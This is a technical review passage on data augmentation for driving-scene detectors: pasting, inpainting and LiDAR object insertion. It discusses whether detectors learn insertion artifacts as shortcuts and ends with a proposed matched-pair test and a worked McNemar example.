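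The experiments on placement provide better evidence. The researchers inserted all classes equally often, although cars make up 37.1% of the real objects and trailers 0.6%, so the ratio of inserted to real objects was about 60 times higher for trailers than for cars. If the detector had relied mainly on artifacts, real trailers should have gained little. With plausible placement at full resolution, AP for trailers rose from 21.7 to 25.3, the largest gain of any class, while AP for cars rose by 0.5 points. AP for construction vehicles, the next rarest class, rose from 35.0 to 37.5.

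In one case, at low resolution, random placement lowered AP on real trailers from 17.2 to 15.8, although the average over all classes rose. Plausible placement with the same generator raised trailer AP to 18.6. Wrong surroundings explain this difference better than artifacts do, unless the detector relies on artifacts when the surroundings don't help.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation*, report recall for rare classes directly. Their method first plans where new objects will go, as does MonoPlace3D (2025), which learns where 3D boxes can plausibly stand. It then fills the planned boxes with an inpainting model. They tested detection on UAVDT, a set of drone images of traffic in which more than 90% of the objects are cars. In separate experiments, they inserted two buses or two trucks into 40% of the training images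 and added the edited images to the originals. AP50 is average precision when a predicted box must overlap the labelled one by at least half.

| Training data | Bus recall | Bus AP50 | Truck recall | Truck AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 40.3% | 22.9 | 24.6% | 7.2 |
| With copy-paste | 40.8% | 26.8 | 15.2% | 6.6 |
| With X-Paste | 46.4% | 28.3 | 20.2% | 9.4 |
| With their method | 52.2% | 31.0 | 31.6% | 12.2 |

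Copy-paste reduced recall for real trucks by more than a third, but the mean AP50 over all classes rose slightly, from 34.1 to 34.3, so pasting trucks would appear helpful from the average alone.

A detector that had learned to recognize pasted trucks by their edges would miss real ones in this way. But the drop in recall could have other causes. The software scaled each pasted truck to about the median height of all vehicles, and since most vehicles are cars, many trucks were probably too small. It also placed them in the lower part of the image without checking whether there was road there. The confidence threshold could also have contributed, since recall depends on it and AP50, which covers all thresholds, fell by only 0.6 points. Buses went through the same process, and their recall didn't fall.

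The success of the new method doesn't show whether the detector trained with copy-paste had come to rely on seams either. The new method improved appearance, size and position together, and Huang and colleagues also chose its images differently, reserving a tenth of them for difficult scenes. A test with re-inserted real trucks could answer the question.

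## Detectors for unknown obstacles trained on pasted objects

Developers who use outlier exposure to flag objects of no known class often train with only pasted examples of such objects, so the inserted share of the "unknown" class is 1. By the earlier odds calculation, an ideal classifier trained on such data would never flag a real obstacle. Networks trained this way still find many real obstacles, so they can't be relying on artifacts alone, though they may rely on them in part.

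### How outlier exposure works

A segmentation network assigns one of its known classes to every pixel, even where none fits. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger that a network confidently labelled as a person. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous error, in which a network trained on Cityscapes often labelled obstacles as road, also with high confidence. Object detectors usually miss unknown objects altogether, because they learn to treat unlabelled objects as background.

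Early versions of outlier exposure added whole photographs from datasets such as COCO to the training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, later researchers got better results by pasting single objects into the driving scenes, as in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021).

Zhang and colleagues start with a network that has already learned the Cityscapes classes, and retrain only its final layer. For each pixel, this layer computes a score λ for every known class. The researchers treat each class as a yes-or-no question, where the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability of "yes". On a pasted object the right answer is "no" for all classes, so the loss for such a pixel is

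(1/K) · Σ −log σ(−s · λₖ)

The sum runs over the K = 5 classes with the highest scores, and s is a constant. Training lowers these scores, including the score for "road", which tends to be high. During driving, the network flags pixels where every known class has a low score.

Researchers evaluate such a network by computing AP over pixels. They also report FPR95, the percentage of normal pixels the network wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. Lower FPR95 is better.

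### Objects from a different camera

COCO photographs come from many cameras, whereas the images in a driving dataset usually come from one type of camera. Zhang and colleagues call this difference in style an "obvious shortcut", because a network could find the pasted objects by style alone. Before pasting an object, they redraw it with ISSA, a generative model trained on Cityscapes that can apply the style of one image to the content of another.

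They tested the effect on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of photographs of real obstacles. The table shows average precision (AP) for several ways of turning the class scores into an anomaly score.

| Anomaly score based on | No pasted objects | Pasted, original style | Pasted, aligned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 6.0 | 32.3 | 51.2 |
| Spread of the probabilities (entropy) | 13.9 | 47.1 | 63.5 |
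| Highest class score | 18.8 | 51.8 | 67.4 |
| Smoothed highest score (energy) | 25.8 | 52.3 | 69.9 |
| Highest minus lowest score | – | 45.0 | 66.3 |

Retraining with unaligned objects added between 26 and 33 points wherever a comparison is possible, and style alignment added a further 15.6 to 21.3. The network therefore learned much that worked on real obstacles even when the supposedly obvious shortcut was available.

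Alignment may help by narrowing the domain gap rather than by removing a shortcut. The test photographs come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so aligned training objects also look more like the test obstacles. Results on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 photographs from the internet, help a little to distinguish the two explanations. Real obstacles in those photographs also match the style of their surroundings, so a network freed from the shortcut should do better there too. On Lost & Found, the method reached an AP of 70.9 with the energy score, against 58.8 for the 2021 method without alignment. On Road Anomaly, the figures were 46.4 and 45.1. The advantage almost disappeared when the camera changed, which fits a domain gap better than a shortcut. However, the two methods also use different losses, and unfamiliar scenery made the task harder for both.

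Redrawing may also leave the generator's own traces on every aligned object, and the inserted share is still 1.

### Sharp edges and rough roads

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that erases the road in overlapping squares of 200 by 200 pixels and fills each one from its surroundings. An obstacle that lies entirely inside a square disappears. A separate network then compares the result with the original image and marks the differences that indicate an obstacle. To train this network, the researchers pasted small cut-outs of people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs onto the road in Cityscapes images. The cut-outs also came from Cityscapes, which avoids most of the difference between cameras.

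They write that the sharp edges of these objects made the network oversensitive to fine detail, so it raised false alarms on roads rougher than those in Cityscapes. To correct this, they blurred the training images and added noise at two scales. The table shows how the network performed on real obstacles when they retrained it without the noise.

| Test images | AP with noise | AP without | FPR95 with noise | FPR95 without |
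|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied roads in daylight | 84.7 | 77.7 | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Snowfall | 55.3 | 65.7 | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| Lost & Found, mostly smooth roads | 87.0 | 86.8 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

If a network had learned to respond to sharp edges, we would expect false alarms on rough asphalt, because the road surface would resemble an artifact. But Lis and colleagues say they also added noise to stop the network from overfitting to smooth roads. A network trained only on smooth asphalt might raise the same false alarms even if all its training obstacles were real. Adding noise to the whole image both weakens the edges as a cue and roughens the road, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

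The noise made the results much worse in snow, so a developer who adds it has to check the conditions in which the car will drive, whichever explanation is right.

### Objects of impossible size

*Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) corrected the size of the pasted objects. An object one metre wide at a distance of z metres appears f/z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With the paper's value of 2,265 pixels for Cityscapes, that is 113 pixels at 20 metres and 45 pixels at 50 metres. The 2020 method did not account for this relationship. A cut-out 10 pixels wide, pasted onto the road five metres ahead, would represent an obstacle about 2 centimetres across.

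The newer method picks cut-outs that are the right size in pixels for an obstacle of 25 to 55 centimetres, which is 28 to 62 pixels at 20 metres. It doesn't resize them, which avoids changing their sharpness. The network also receives a map of the expected scale at each point on the road.

The researchers trained the same network three times with each kind of placement. F1, which combines precision and recall, is calculated here over whole obstacles, so a distant box counts as much as a close one. With the correct sizes, F1 rose from 56.1 to 67.1 on RoadObstacle21, a set of real obstacles on varied roads, and from 52.4 to 68.6 on the original Lost and Found images. AP over pixels, which is less relevant to driving, fell slightly on RoadObstacle21, from 77.1 to 75.2. Networks trained with the old placement often covered more of each large object but missed small ones and flagged harmless details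 such as leaves near the car.

Pasting objects at the wrong size led to false alarms, because the old training data labelled specks as obstacles and the network learned to flag specks. Wrong size is an insertion artifact, but this harm differs from the usual worry about seams, which is that the network will ignore the objects' appearance. Part of the gain may also come from matching the object sizes in the test. Obstacles of 10 to 30 centimetres worked best on one set of tuning images and obstacles of 50 to 90 centimetres on another, and Lis and colleagues suggest that these ranges match the typical objects in each set.

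### Benchmarks with pasted and real obstacles

If the test obstacles are pasted too, a method can score well by detecting the pasting. The Fishyscapes benchmark therefore combines pasted and real obstacles. Its Static part puts objects such as cows and sofas from PASCAL VOC into Cityscapes images, with 30 images public and 1,000 hidden. The Web part uses objects from the internet and was designed to change every three months. The Lost & Found part has photographs of real objects on streets and parking lots. Blum and colleagues included it partly to identify methods that "detect image inpainting instead of anomalies". *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that all the benchmark's underlying recordings show clear weather in daytime.

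The table gives some of the original results from 2019.

| Method | AP, pasted (Static) | AP, real (Lost & Found) | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.5 | 0.3 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 | 2.9 | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 10.3 | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 9.8 | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 34.3 | 84.6% | 47.4% |
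| Embedding density | 62.1 | 4.3 | 17.4% | 47.2% |

None of these methods learned from pasted objects. The void classifier, for example, learns "unknown" from regions of Cityscapes that fit none of the classes. Embedding density learns which internal features are normal in Cityscapes and flags unusual ones. So a gap between the columns can't come from a shortcut learned in training, but it could mean that pasted test obstacles are easier to detect.

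AP is a poor measure even of that, because it depends on how common obstacle pixels are. Suppose a network detects 95% of obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 20% of normal ones. Its precision is 11% if obstacles make up 2.5% of all pixels, but only 1.4% if they make up 0.3%, as in Lost & Found. FPR95 doesn't depend on this proportion, and by that measure the void classifier did nearly as well on real obstacles as on pasted ones, although its AP on the real ones was less than a quarter as high.

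Embedding density did worse on real obstacles by both measures, but much of its fall in AP, from 62.1 to 4.3, evidently had nothing to do with detecting pasting. Blum and colleagues point out that the real obstacles are small and that the scenery differs from Cityscapes, which produces false alarms elsewhere in the image. When the benchmark's organisers scored the methods for Lis and colleagues on the road surface alone, embedding density reached an AP of 71.7 on the real test images. The two scores on real images aren't directly comparable, because restricting the area also makes obstacle pixels more common.

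Two editions of the Web part provide better evidence. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues made the pasting more realistic by adding motion blur, blur that depends on distance and a glow like that of overexposure. The AP of embedding density fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while that of the void classifier rose from 52.9 to 56.8. The pasted objects also changed, so the difference in artifacts may not explain all of this. But if the new objects had simply been harder to find, both methods should have done worse, so embedding density was probably responding to the cruder pasting.

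Dirichlet DeepLab, by contrast, did better on real obstacles than on pasted ones. It can detect obstacles without insertion artifacts, but it may still use them when they are present. The Static images may simply be harder for it, because they contain objects in unusual places and some have artificial fog.

Other benchmarks avoid pasting. StreetHazards, which *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) names as an alternative to Fishyscapes, places unusual objects inside a driving simulator. The simulator draws object and street together, so there is no seam between two photographs, but the whole image is artificial. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses only real photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 part consists of images from the internet, in which the objects range from 122 to 883,319 pixels and can appear anywhere. The paper criticises Lost & Found for having scenes that vary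 little and resemble Cityscapes.

Test sets of real photographs contain no insertion artifacts, but a detector can still score low on them for many reasons. Lis and colleagues (2020) tested the embedding density method on two sets of real obstacles, scoring only the road area in each image. The method's AP was 61.1 on the Lost & Found validation images and 2.3 on their own images, which show more varied roads. So a change in road surfaces and objects can produce a gap as large as the one between pasted and real obstacles in the Fishyscapes table.

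### Inpainted outliers in 2026

The remedies for style, edges and size date from 2020 to 2023 and were designed for networks that classify individual pixels. Researchers have since turned to networks that classify whole objects, and to inpainting obstacles instead of pasting them. Open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that match a text description, can also detect many obstacles without training on inserted examples.

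*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including penguins and vacuum cleaners. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint these over existing objects or onto empty road in images from nuImages, then used an open-vocabulary detector to correct the bounding boxes. The resulting 10,702 images contain 15,604 objects labelled "unknown", all of them generated. The researchers then trained an ordinary object detector with "unknown" as an additional class.

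The table compares it on real obstacles with a detector trained without generated objects. Every detection of a known class by this second detector counts as a detection of an unknown object.

| Real test images | Recall without generated objects | Recall with them | False detections without | False detections with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 85.2% | 144 | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 64.6% | 3,932 | 2,565 |
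| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 57.3% | 6,772 | 1,222 |

On RoadObstacle, the detector found 474 of 557 obstacles, although its training data contained no real objects labelled "unknown". The best version of the method reached an AP of 57.6 on the same benchmark, compared with 48.5 for an open-vocabulary detector without this training. Removing the 20 object types that also occur in the tests lowered the ordinary detector's score by at most 1.5 points, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of objects.

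Correct boxes mattered far more than the number of generated objects. The AP on RoadObstacle was 46.4 with a quarter of the edited images and 48.7 with all of them. When the researchers kept the original boxes, it fell from 46.9 to 1.3. Those boxes marked the area chosen for editing, as in *RareCrafter*, so the detector could have learned to look for the edit's border, or to draw loose boxes and report empty road as obstacles. Corrected boxes follow the object, so a detector can place them accurately only if it has learned something about the object's outline.

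When an edit produced no object, Ilyas and colleagues deleted its box. They don't report whether they also restored the original pixels. If they left the edits in place, those areas contained the generator's traces but no object, which would have made the traces a less reliable sign of an object.

### Why these networks find real obstacles

The odds calculation assumes a classifier that detects every artifact and uses it optimally. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their network, which can use an artifact only if the earlier layers encode it. Those layers had learned to tell roads from cars and people, and detecting pasted objects did not help with that task.

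Some of the artifacts also have counterparts on real roads. A pasted crate has a sharp outline and a colour unlike asphalt, but so does a real crate. Even if pasting exaggerates this contrast, it may still help a detector find real obstacles. JSRNet, an earlier detector, is an extreme case. Lis and colleagues describe its training "obstacles" as random polygons filled with a single colour or with a copied piece of the same image, so most of them look like no particular object. JSRNet still reached an AP of 74.2 on real obstacles in Lost and Found, but only 28.1 on the more varied roads of RoadObstacle21, perhaps because ordinary road surfaces there also contain strong contrasts.

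An error in the data of Ilyas and colleagues shows that a detector can respond to the object even when artifacts would be more useful. In 1,307 places where the generator should have replaced a car with something unusual, it painted another car. Without the correction step, these generated cars carried the label "unknown", while more than 36,000 recorded cars carried the label "car". Only the traces of editing reliably separated the two groups. A detector that fully exploited those traces would have recognised real cars just as well despite the wrong labels. Instead, its AP for real cars was 51.0, compared with 54.7 after the researchers restored the original cars and labels, so it had apparently confused the two groups, at least in part. The restored images also contained more real cars, but the increase was under 4% and is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

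Other results could reflect partial reliance on artifacts. As Ilyas and colleagues trained their detector for longer, its AP on LostAndFound fell steadily, from 36.1 after one pass through the data to 27.5 after four, while its accuracy on known classes rose. Growing reliance on a shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would overfitting to the training streets or to the 90 kinds of object. The researchers don't attribute the decline to artifacts.

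AP can also be perfect when a network relies partly on artifacts, because it depends only on how the network ranks obstacles against everything else. Suppose a pasted crate scores 6, with 4 points from its appearance and 2 from artifacts. A real crate then scores 4, and if bare road never scores above 1, the AP on real images is still perfect. But if the developer sets the alarm threshold at 5 because every pasted crate exceeds it, the car will miss every real crate.

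## Objects inserted into LiDAR data

Developers of 3D detectors routinely copy objects from one LiDAR scan into another, which usually raises accuracy on real scans. The edited scans are often physically impossible, with laser beams that seem to pass through walls. Correcting such errors has made little difference to accuracy in experiments so far, but none tested directly whether a detector relies on the errors.

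### What a laser scan records

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses in fixed directions and times their return. Each pulse that comes back from a surface gives one point, with three coordinates and an intensity (the strength of the reflection). Together, the points form the point cloud. Each point also implies that the space between it and the sensor was empty, and that the pulse recorded nothing behind it.

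A wheelchair user pasted into an image covers the pixels behind them. Adding points to a point cloud removes nothing, so the developer has to delete the points that the person would block. The wheels must also touch the ground, and the number of points must suit the distance. An object of width w and height h at distance d receives about

w · h / (d² · Δθ · Δφ)

points, where Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. With angles of 0.33 and 1.3 degrees, roughly those of the nuScenes sensor, a wheelchair user 0.7 metres wide and 1.3 metres tall receives about 70 points at 10 metres but only four at 40 metres. A developer who moves the 70 points to 40 metres creates a person far denser than any real one at that distance. To avoid this, *VirtualPainting* divides space into cells that match the sensor's angular resolution and merges points that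 lie very close together in a cell.

### Ground-truth sampling

The routine method for inserting objects into LiDAR data is ground-truth sampling, which Yan, Mao and Li (2018) introduced with the LiDAR detector *SECOND*. They built a database of every labelled object in the training set, together with the points inside its box. During training, the software picks objects from the database at random and adds their points and labels to the current scan, discarding any that collide with another object.

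Ground-truth sampling is meant to make up for the small number of objects in each scan. The detector compares about 70,000 candidate boxes per scan with the labels, and each object matches only four to six of them. On cars in the KITTI driving dataset, ground-truth sampling made training converge much faster and improved the final accuracy.

If an object keeps its original position relative to the sensor, its density and scan pattern stay approximately right. Other artifacts remain:

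- The points behind the object are still there, so it casts no LiDAR shadow, the empty region behind a real object.
- It may stand behind a wall that should hide it, or in a hedge, because the collision test covers only other objects.
- It may float above the road or sink into it if the ground has a different height in the new scan.
- The camera image shows nothing at its position.

Yan and colleagues also rotated each labelled object by up to 90 degrees in either direction and shifted it at random. After a quarter turn, a car's points lie on a side the sensor could not have scanned from that angle, and the car's old shadow stays where it was. They did this to recorded objects as well as inserted ones, so nearly every object in training has such traces and the background has none. By the earlier odds calculation, an ideal classifier would reject undisturbed real cars. But the detector reached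 an AP of 76.5 on real KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, so it can't have depended on these traces alone. It also grouped the points into cells 20 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres high, which may have hidden some finer irregularities.

### Correcting the occlusion

In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) tested whether impossible lines of sight matter. They traced each laser pulse's path, marked every cell of space as free, occupied or unknown, and gave this visibility map to a detector along with the points. If a trailer is pasted behind a wall, the map shows free space on both sides of the wall, which a real scan would not.

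They pasted trucks, buses and trailers, and compared ordinary pasting with two corrections. One removes the parts of pasted objects that the scene should hide. The other keeps the objects and removes whatever stands in front of them, such as part of a wall. The table shows results on real nuScenes scans.

| Pasted objects | mAP | AP, buses | AP, trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 22.7 |
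| Pasted without correction | 33.5 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Hidden objects removed | 32.9 | 41.6 | 25.7 |
| Obstructions removed | 34.0 | 53.0 | 30.6 |

Removing hidden objects gave correct lines of sight but lost most of the gain for buses. Hu and colleagues explain that most pasted trucks and trailers were heavily hidden, so this correction deleted them. Having enough examples evidently mattered more than correct occlusion. Cutting away obstructions beat uncorrected pasting by 0.5 points of mAP. When Hu and colleagues trained their final model five more times, the standard deviation of mAP was 0.2 points, so the 0.5-point difference between single runs is suggestive at best.

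Another of their comparisons bears more directly on shortcuts. Without the visibility map, uncorrected pasting raised mAP by 2.4 points (from 29.1 to 31.5) and bus AP by 11.1. With the map, it raised mAP by 2.2 points and bus AP by 11.8. The map makes the impossible lines of sight much easier to detect, so a detector that relied on them should have gained less from pasting with the map. The gain hardly changed, which is evidence against a strong shortcut of this kind, although the network may have ignored that part of the map.

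Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *PointAugmenting*, also found no clear benefit from correct occlusion when a detector used LiDAR alone. Its mAP was 32.8 without pasting, 37.6 with ordinary pasting and 37.4 when the software removed the hidden points. Ordinary pasting raised AP for bicycles from 1.7 to 8.6 but lowered it for one rare class, construction vehicles, from 3.7 to 2.0. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but at such low scores it may also be chance.

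### Objects missing from the camera image

Many detectors combine LiDAR with cameras. If a developer pastes a wheelchair user only into the point cloud, the camera image still shows empty road, but the label marks a person there. The detector may learn to give the camera too little weight. This would most impair the detection of distant people, for whom the LiDAR records only a few points and the image could help most.

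*EPNet++* (2021) leaves out ground-truth sampling, partly because of this mismatch and partly because placing objects correctly requires knowing where the road surface is. *CAT-Det* (2022) deals with the mismatch by pasting objects into the point cloud only and adding a training objective that brings matching LiDAR and camera features closer together and pushes others apart.

For each inserted object, Wang and colleagues add its points to the LiDAR scan and paste a rectangular patch from the original photograph into the camera image. Their software removes LiDAR points that the object would hide and pastes the patches from far to near, so closer objects cover more distant ones. Each patch includes some of the old background, which leaves a seam around the object.

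The method of Wang and colleagues avoids inserting objects that would overlap too much from the sensor's viewpoint. According to *MLF-DET* (2023), this check discards most of the sampled objects and so weakens the effect of pasting. *AutoAlignV2* (2022) reports slightly better results with a simpler scheme that neither removes hidden points nor checks for overlap in the image. The results for two sensors resemble those for LiDAR alone in this respect.

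### Ending the training without pasted objects

Wang and colleagues stopped pasting objects for the last five of 20 training epochs, so the detector finished training on unaltered data. They trained on an eighth of the nuScenes training set and tested on the full validation set.

| Training of the camera and LiDAR detector | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 42.6 | 50.0 |
| Pasting throughout | 47.5 | 55.6 |
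| Pasting, except in the last five epochs | 48.8 | 56.8 |

Pasting raised mAP by 4.9 points, and stopping it early added another 1.3. Wang and colleagues explain that pasting disturbs the real data distribution, so the detector benefits from learning on real scenes at the end. *Group Regression for Query Based Object Detection and Tracking* (2023) uses the same strategy, training for 35 epochs with pasting and then five without, because unnaturally placed objects could mislead a network that relates distant parts of a scene.

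An artifact shortcut would explain the gain. In the final epochs no object has a seam or a missing shadow, so a detector that relied on these traces would miss objects, and training would correct this. But the gain could also come from a change in how often objects occur. Pasting fills a scan with more buses and bicycles than a real street has, and a detector trained on such scans will predict too many of them.

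This difference in frequency alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If pasting makes buses five times as common, an ideal classifier's odds for "bus" against background become five times too high everywhere. The ranking of its detections doesn't change, so AP stays the same. Frequency could still affect AP through confusion between classes, such as buses and trucks. Pasting also changes where objects appear and what is next to them, which can alter the ranking.

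Wang and colleagues also describe a problem unrelated to shortcuts. Their image features come from a network trained to detect objects in photographs, and in some edited images this network missed a pasted bus behind other objects or a traffic cone whose colour resembled the background of a pasted patch. The camera features were therefore sometimes worse in edited scenes than in real ones, and the detector may have learned to rely on them too little. They give this as one reason for stopping early.

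The ablation therefore shows that finishing on real data helps, but it doesn't separate an artifact shortcut from the effect of object frequency. Training for the last five epochs on scenes with re-inserted real objects would separate them better, because it would restore the natural number and position of objects but keep the artifacts. If the 1.3-point gain disappeared, the artifacts would be the likely cause.

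### Rebuilding the scan around the object

*LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2024) corrects most of the geometric artifacts of ground-truth sampling. It first removes existing objects and uses a generative model to fill in the background they had hidden. It then takes a car from a library and places it on the nearest ground point. Another network has already filled in the sides of the library cars that the LiDAR did not capture.

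To imitate the scan pattern, the software divides space into cells by distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle. It replaces the car's dense points with one point at the centre of each occupied cell. It then keeps only the nearest occupied cell in each direction, so the car hides its own far side and everything behind it.

The gap between edited and real scans was measured with VoxelNeXt, a detector trained only on real nuScenes data. In the edited validation scans, the inserted cars stood where real ones had been, so placement could not affect the result.

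| Training data | Test data | mAP | AP, cars | Mean AP, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Edited | 0.340 | 0.785 | 0.290 |
| Real | Real | 0.361 | 0.672 | 0.326 |
| Edited, then real | Real | 0.368 | 0.672 | 0.334 |

The difference in mAP between edited and real scans is only 0.021 because two larger differences partly offset each other. Inserted cars were easier to detect than real ones, and the other classes were harder. Ho and colleagues suggest that the inserted cars may be too simple because the software doesn't model ray drop, the loss of pulses that return too little light. They attribute the lower scores for other classes mostly to false alarms in the filled-in background.

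The detector had never trained on edited scans, so it could not have learned to associate their artifacts with cars. Its AP was still 17% higher on inserted cars than on real ones. Inserted objects can therefore be easier to detect even when the detector has not learned a shortcut, a possibility that the experiment by Kisantal and colleagues did not rule out.

For the pretraining experiment, the researchers moved the cars by up to 2.5 metres and turned them by up to 45 degrees. One detector trained for 15 epochs on these edited scans and then for 40 on real ones, while the other trained only on the real scans, also for 40 epochs. The pretrained detector scored 0.007 higher in mAP, but its longer training may explain the gain. Zeng and colleagues found the same problem in studies of generated camera images.

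AP for cars, the only class Ho and colleagues inserted, did not change. The gain came from the other classes, and they attribute it to fewer false alarms. The filled-in areas may have helped, because they work somewhat like artifact-only edits. If the detector learned a car shortcut from the edited scans, 40 epochs of training on real data removed any visible harm.

### Joint insertion and newer work

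Newer methods generate the camera and LiDAR data of an object together. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts from one photograph of the object and a 3D box that sets its position, size and heading. It turns the LiDAR scan into an image with 32 rows, one for each laser beam, whose pixels store distance and intensity. A diffusion model then fills in the object in both the camera image and this LiDAR image, sharing information between the two so that they agree. Finally, *MObI* copies the result back into the original scene, mostly within the object's box.

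They tested the method on 372 real cars and pedestrians in nuScenes, replacing each with a version generated from a photograph of it at another moment. This resembles re-inserting real objects, except that the model redraws them. The detector, BEVFusion, had been trained only on real data.

| Measure | Cars, original | Cars, re-inserted | Pedestrians, original | Pedestrians, re-inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
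| AP over the edited scenes | 0.885 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Position error | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |
| Heading error | 1.4° | 9.2° | 26° | 43° |

AP hardly fell, but it covers every car or pedestrian in the scene, and the researchers replaced only one object per frame. The position and heading errors, which cover only the re-inserted objects, show a clearer gap. The researchers also selected large, clearly visible objects with at least 64 LiDAR points, so the results may not hold for a distant wheelchair user.

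The edited LiDAR data still contains some artifacts. The autoencoder that compresses the LiDAR image shifts an object's points by a median of 3.7 centimetres before the model generates anything. In one published example, some background points remained behind an inserted car. The edit can also change neighbouring objects that overlap its mask. Buburuzan and colleagues present the method mainly for testing perception software and did not train a detector on its output, so their results can't show whether a detector would learn these traces.

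*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) applies outlier exposure to the detection of unknown obstacles in LiDAR data. It places 3D models from the ModelNet collection on roads and other flat surfaces as examples of anomalies. The software converts the combined scan to a range image, in which each pixel holds the distance measured in one direction, and then back to points. This gives the object the sensor's scan pattern and removes occluded points. The recorded background goes through the same conversion, so traces of the conversion don't distinguish the object from the background.

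Intensity is harder to match. The software scales the object's values to the scan's average intensity and adds a little random noise to each point. But a real mattress and a real metal ladder reflect laser light very differently, so a network could still learn that anomalies have roughly average intensity. Drawing each object's intensity from the range that real materials show could make this cue less reliable.

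## How to test whether a model relies on artifacts

Most experiments with inserted objects compare how well detectors trained on different data score on real images. The scores alone don't show which cues a detector uses. To find out, testers have to change the object and the artifacts separately and see how the trained detector responds.

### Four conditions and a matched pair

Test images fall into four kinds, depending on whether a region contains an object and whether it has insertion artifacts.

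| | No insertion artifacts | Insertion artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Real object as photographed | Inserted object |
| No object | Untouched background | Artifact-only edit |

A detector that recognises wheelchair users and one that recognises only insertion artifacts produce the same results on inserted wheelchair users and untouched background. Their results differ on real photographs of wheelchair users and on images edited to contain the artifacts but no wheelchair user, so those are the images to test. A detector may use both cues, so testers have to measure how often each one changes the result.

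Comparing how well a model detects inserted and real objects is easy, but a difference is only weak evidence that the model relies on artifacts, because the inserted wheelchair users also differ from the real ones in pose, size, position and lighting. Inserted objects can also simply be easier to detect, as Ho and colleagues found for cars in LiDAR scans.

To test whether a detector relies on insertion artifacts, testers can compare its results on matched pairs of images, one showing a real object as photographed and the other showing the same object re-inserted in its original place. The pose and surroundings stay the same, so any change in detection comes from the insertion process. That process may still alter the object, for example by smoothing the spokes of a wheel or sharpening a person's outline. To allow for this, testers can run the same pairs through a control detector trained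 on the same real images but without inserted objects. If re-insertion improves detection only for the detector trained on inserted objects, that training is the likely cause.

Comparing artifact-only edits with untouched background shows whether artifacts can trigger a detection by themselves. If they can't, the detector may still rely on them when it also has some evidence of an object. The earlier odds calculation explains why. With an inserted share p and a background artifact rate r, adding an artifact multiplies an ideal classifier's odds by

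p · (1 − r) / (r · (1 − p))

For p = 0.9 and r = 0.001, this factor is about 9,000. It raises the odds for a half-hidden wheelchair user from 0.4:1 to about 3,600:1. For a patch of road with odds of 1 in a million, the same factor gives a probability of only 0.9%. The classifier relies on the artifact equally in both cases, but only the wheelchair user's score crosses the detection threshold. Testers should therefore compare confidence scores before and after each edit, as well as count detections.

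The edits also have to reproduce the artifacts in the training data, and the way to do this depends on the insertion method:

- For pasted objects, testers can cut out a real wheelchair user with the same masking software, blend them back in and, as a control, paste a piece of road in the shape of a wheelchair user.
- For inpainted objects, they can pass the region through the autoencoder without generating anything, which Nebioglu and colleagues found reproduces nearly all of the change in fine detail. For the control, they can ask the generator for empty road.
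- For rendered objects, they can apply the same blur, noise and colour matching to a real person, but this doesn't reproduce the simplified surfaces of a 3D model.

Some artifacts are hard to test this way. A shadow can't be missing from empty road, for instance, because nothing is there to cast one. A wheelchair user cut out of the test image already matches its light and camera noise, unlike one taken from a web photograph. If the detector doesn't respond to the edits, this is evidence only about the artifacts the edits contain.

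### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, testers collect images of 200 real wheelchair users, each from a different scene and none from the training data. At a confidence threshold fixed in advance, the detector finds 140 of the users in the original photographs and 184 after re-insertion.

| | Found after re-insertion | Missed after re-insertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found as photographed | 136 | 4 | 140 |
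| Missed as photographed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

Re-insertion changed the result for 52 people, with 48 gained and 4 lost. If it had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, so the testers would expect about 26 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from this:

(48 − 4)² / (48 + 4) ≈ 37

The statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance in about 5% of tests and reaches 37 in about one in a billion. Recall rises by 22 percentage points, from 70% to 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 28 points for the gain.

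A much smaller test could have been inconclusive. If the detector had gained five of 20 wheelchair users and lost none, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance in 6% of tests. This is a practical problem for rare classes such as wheelchair users, which the developer inserted because real images were scarce.

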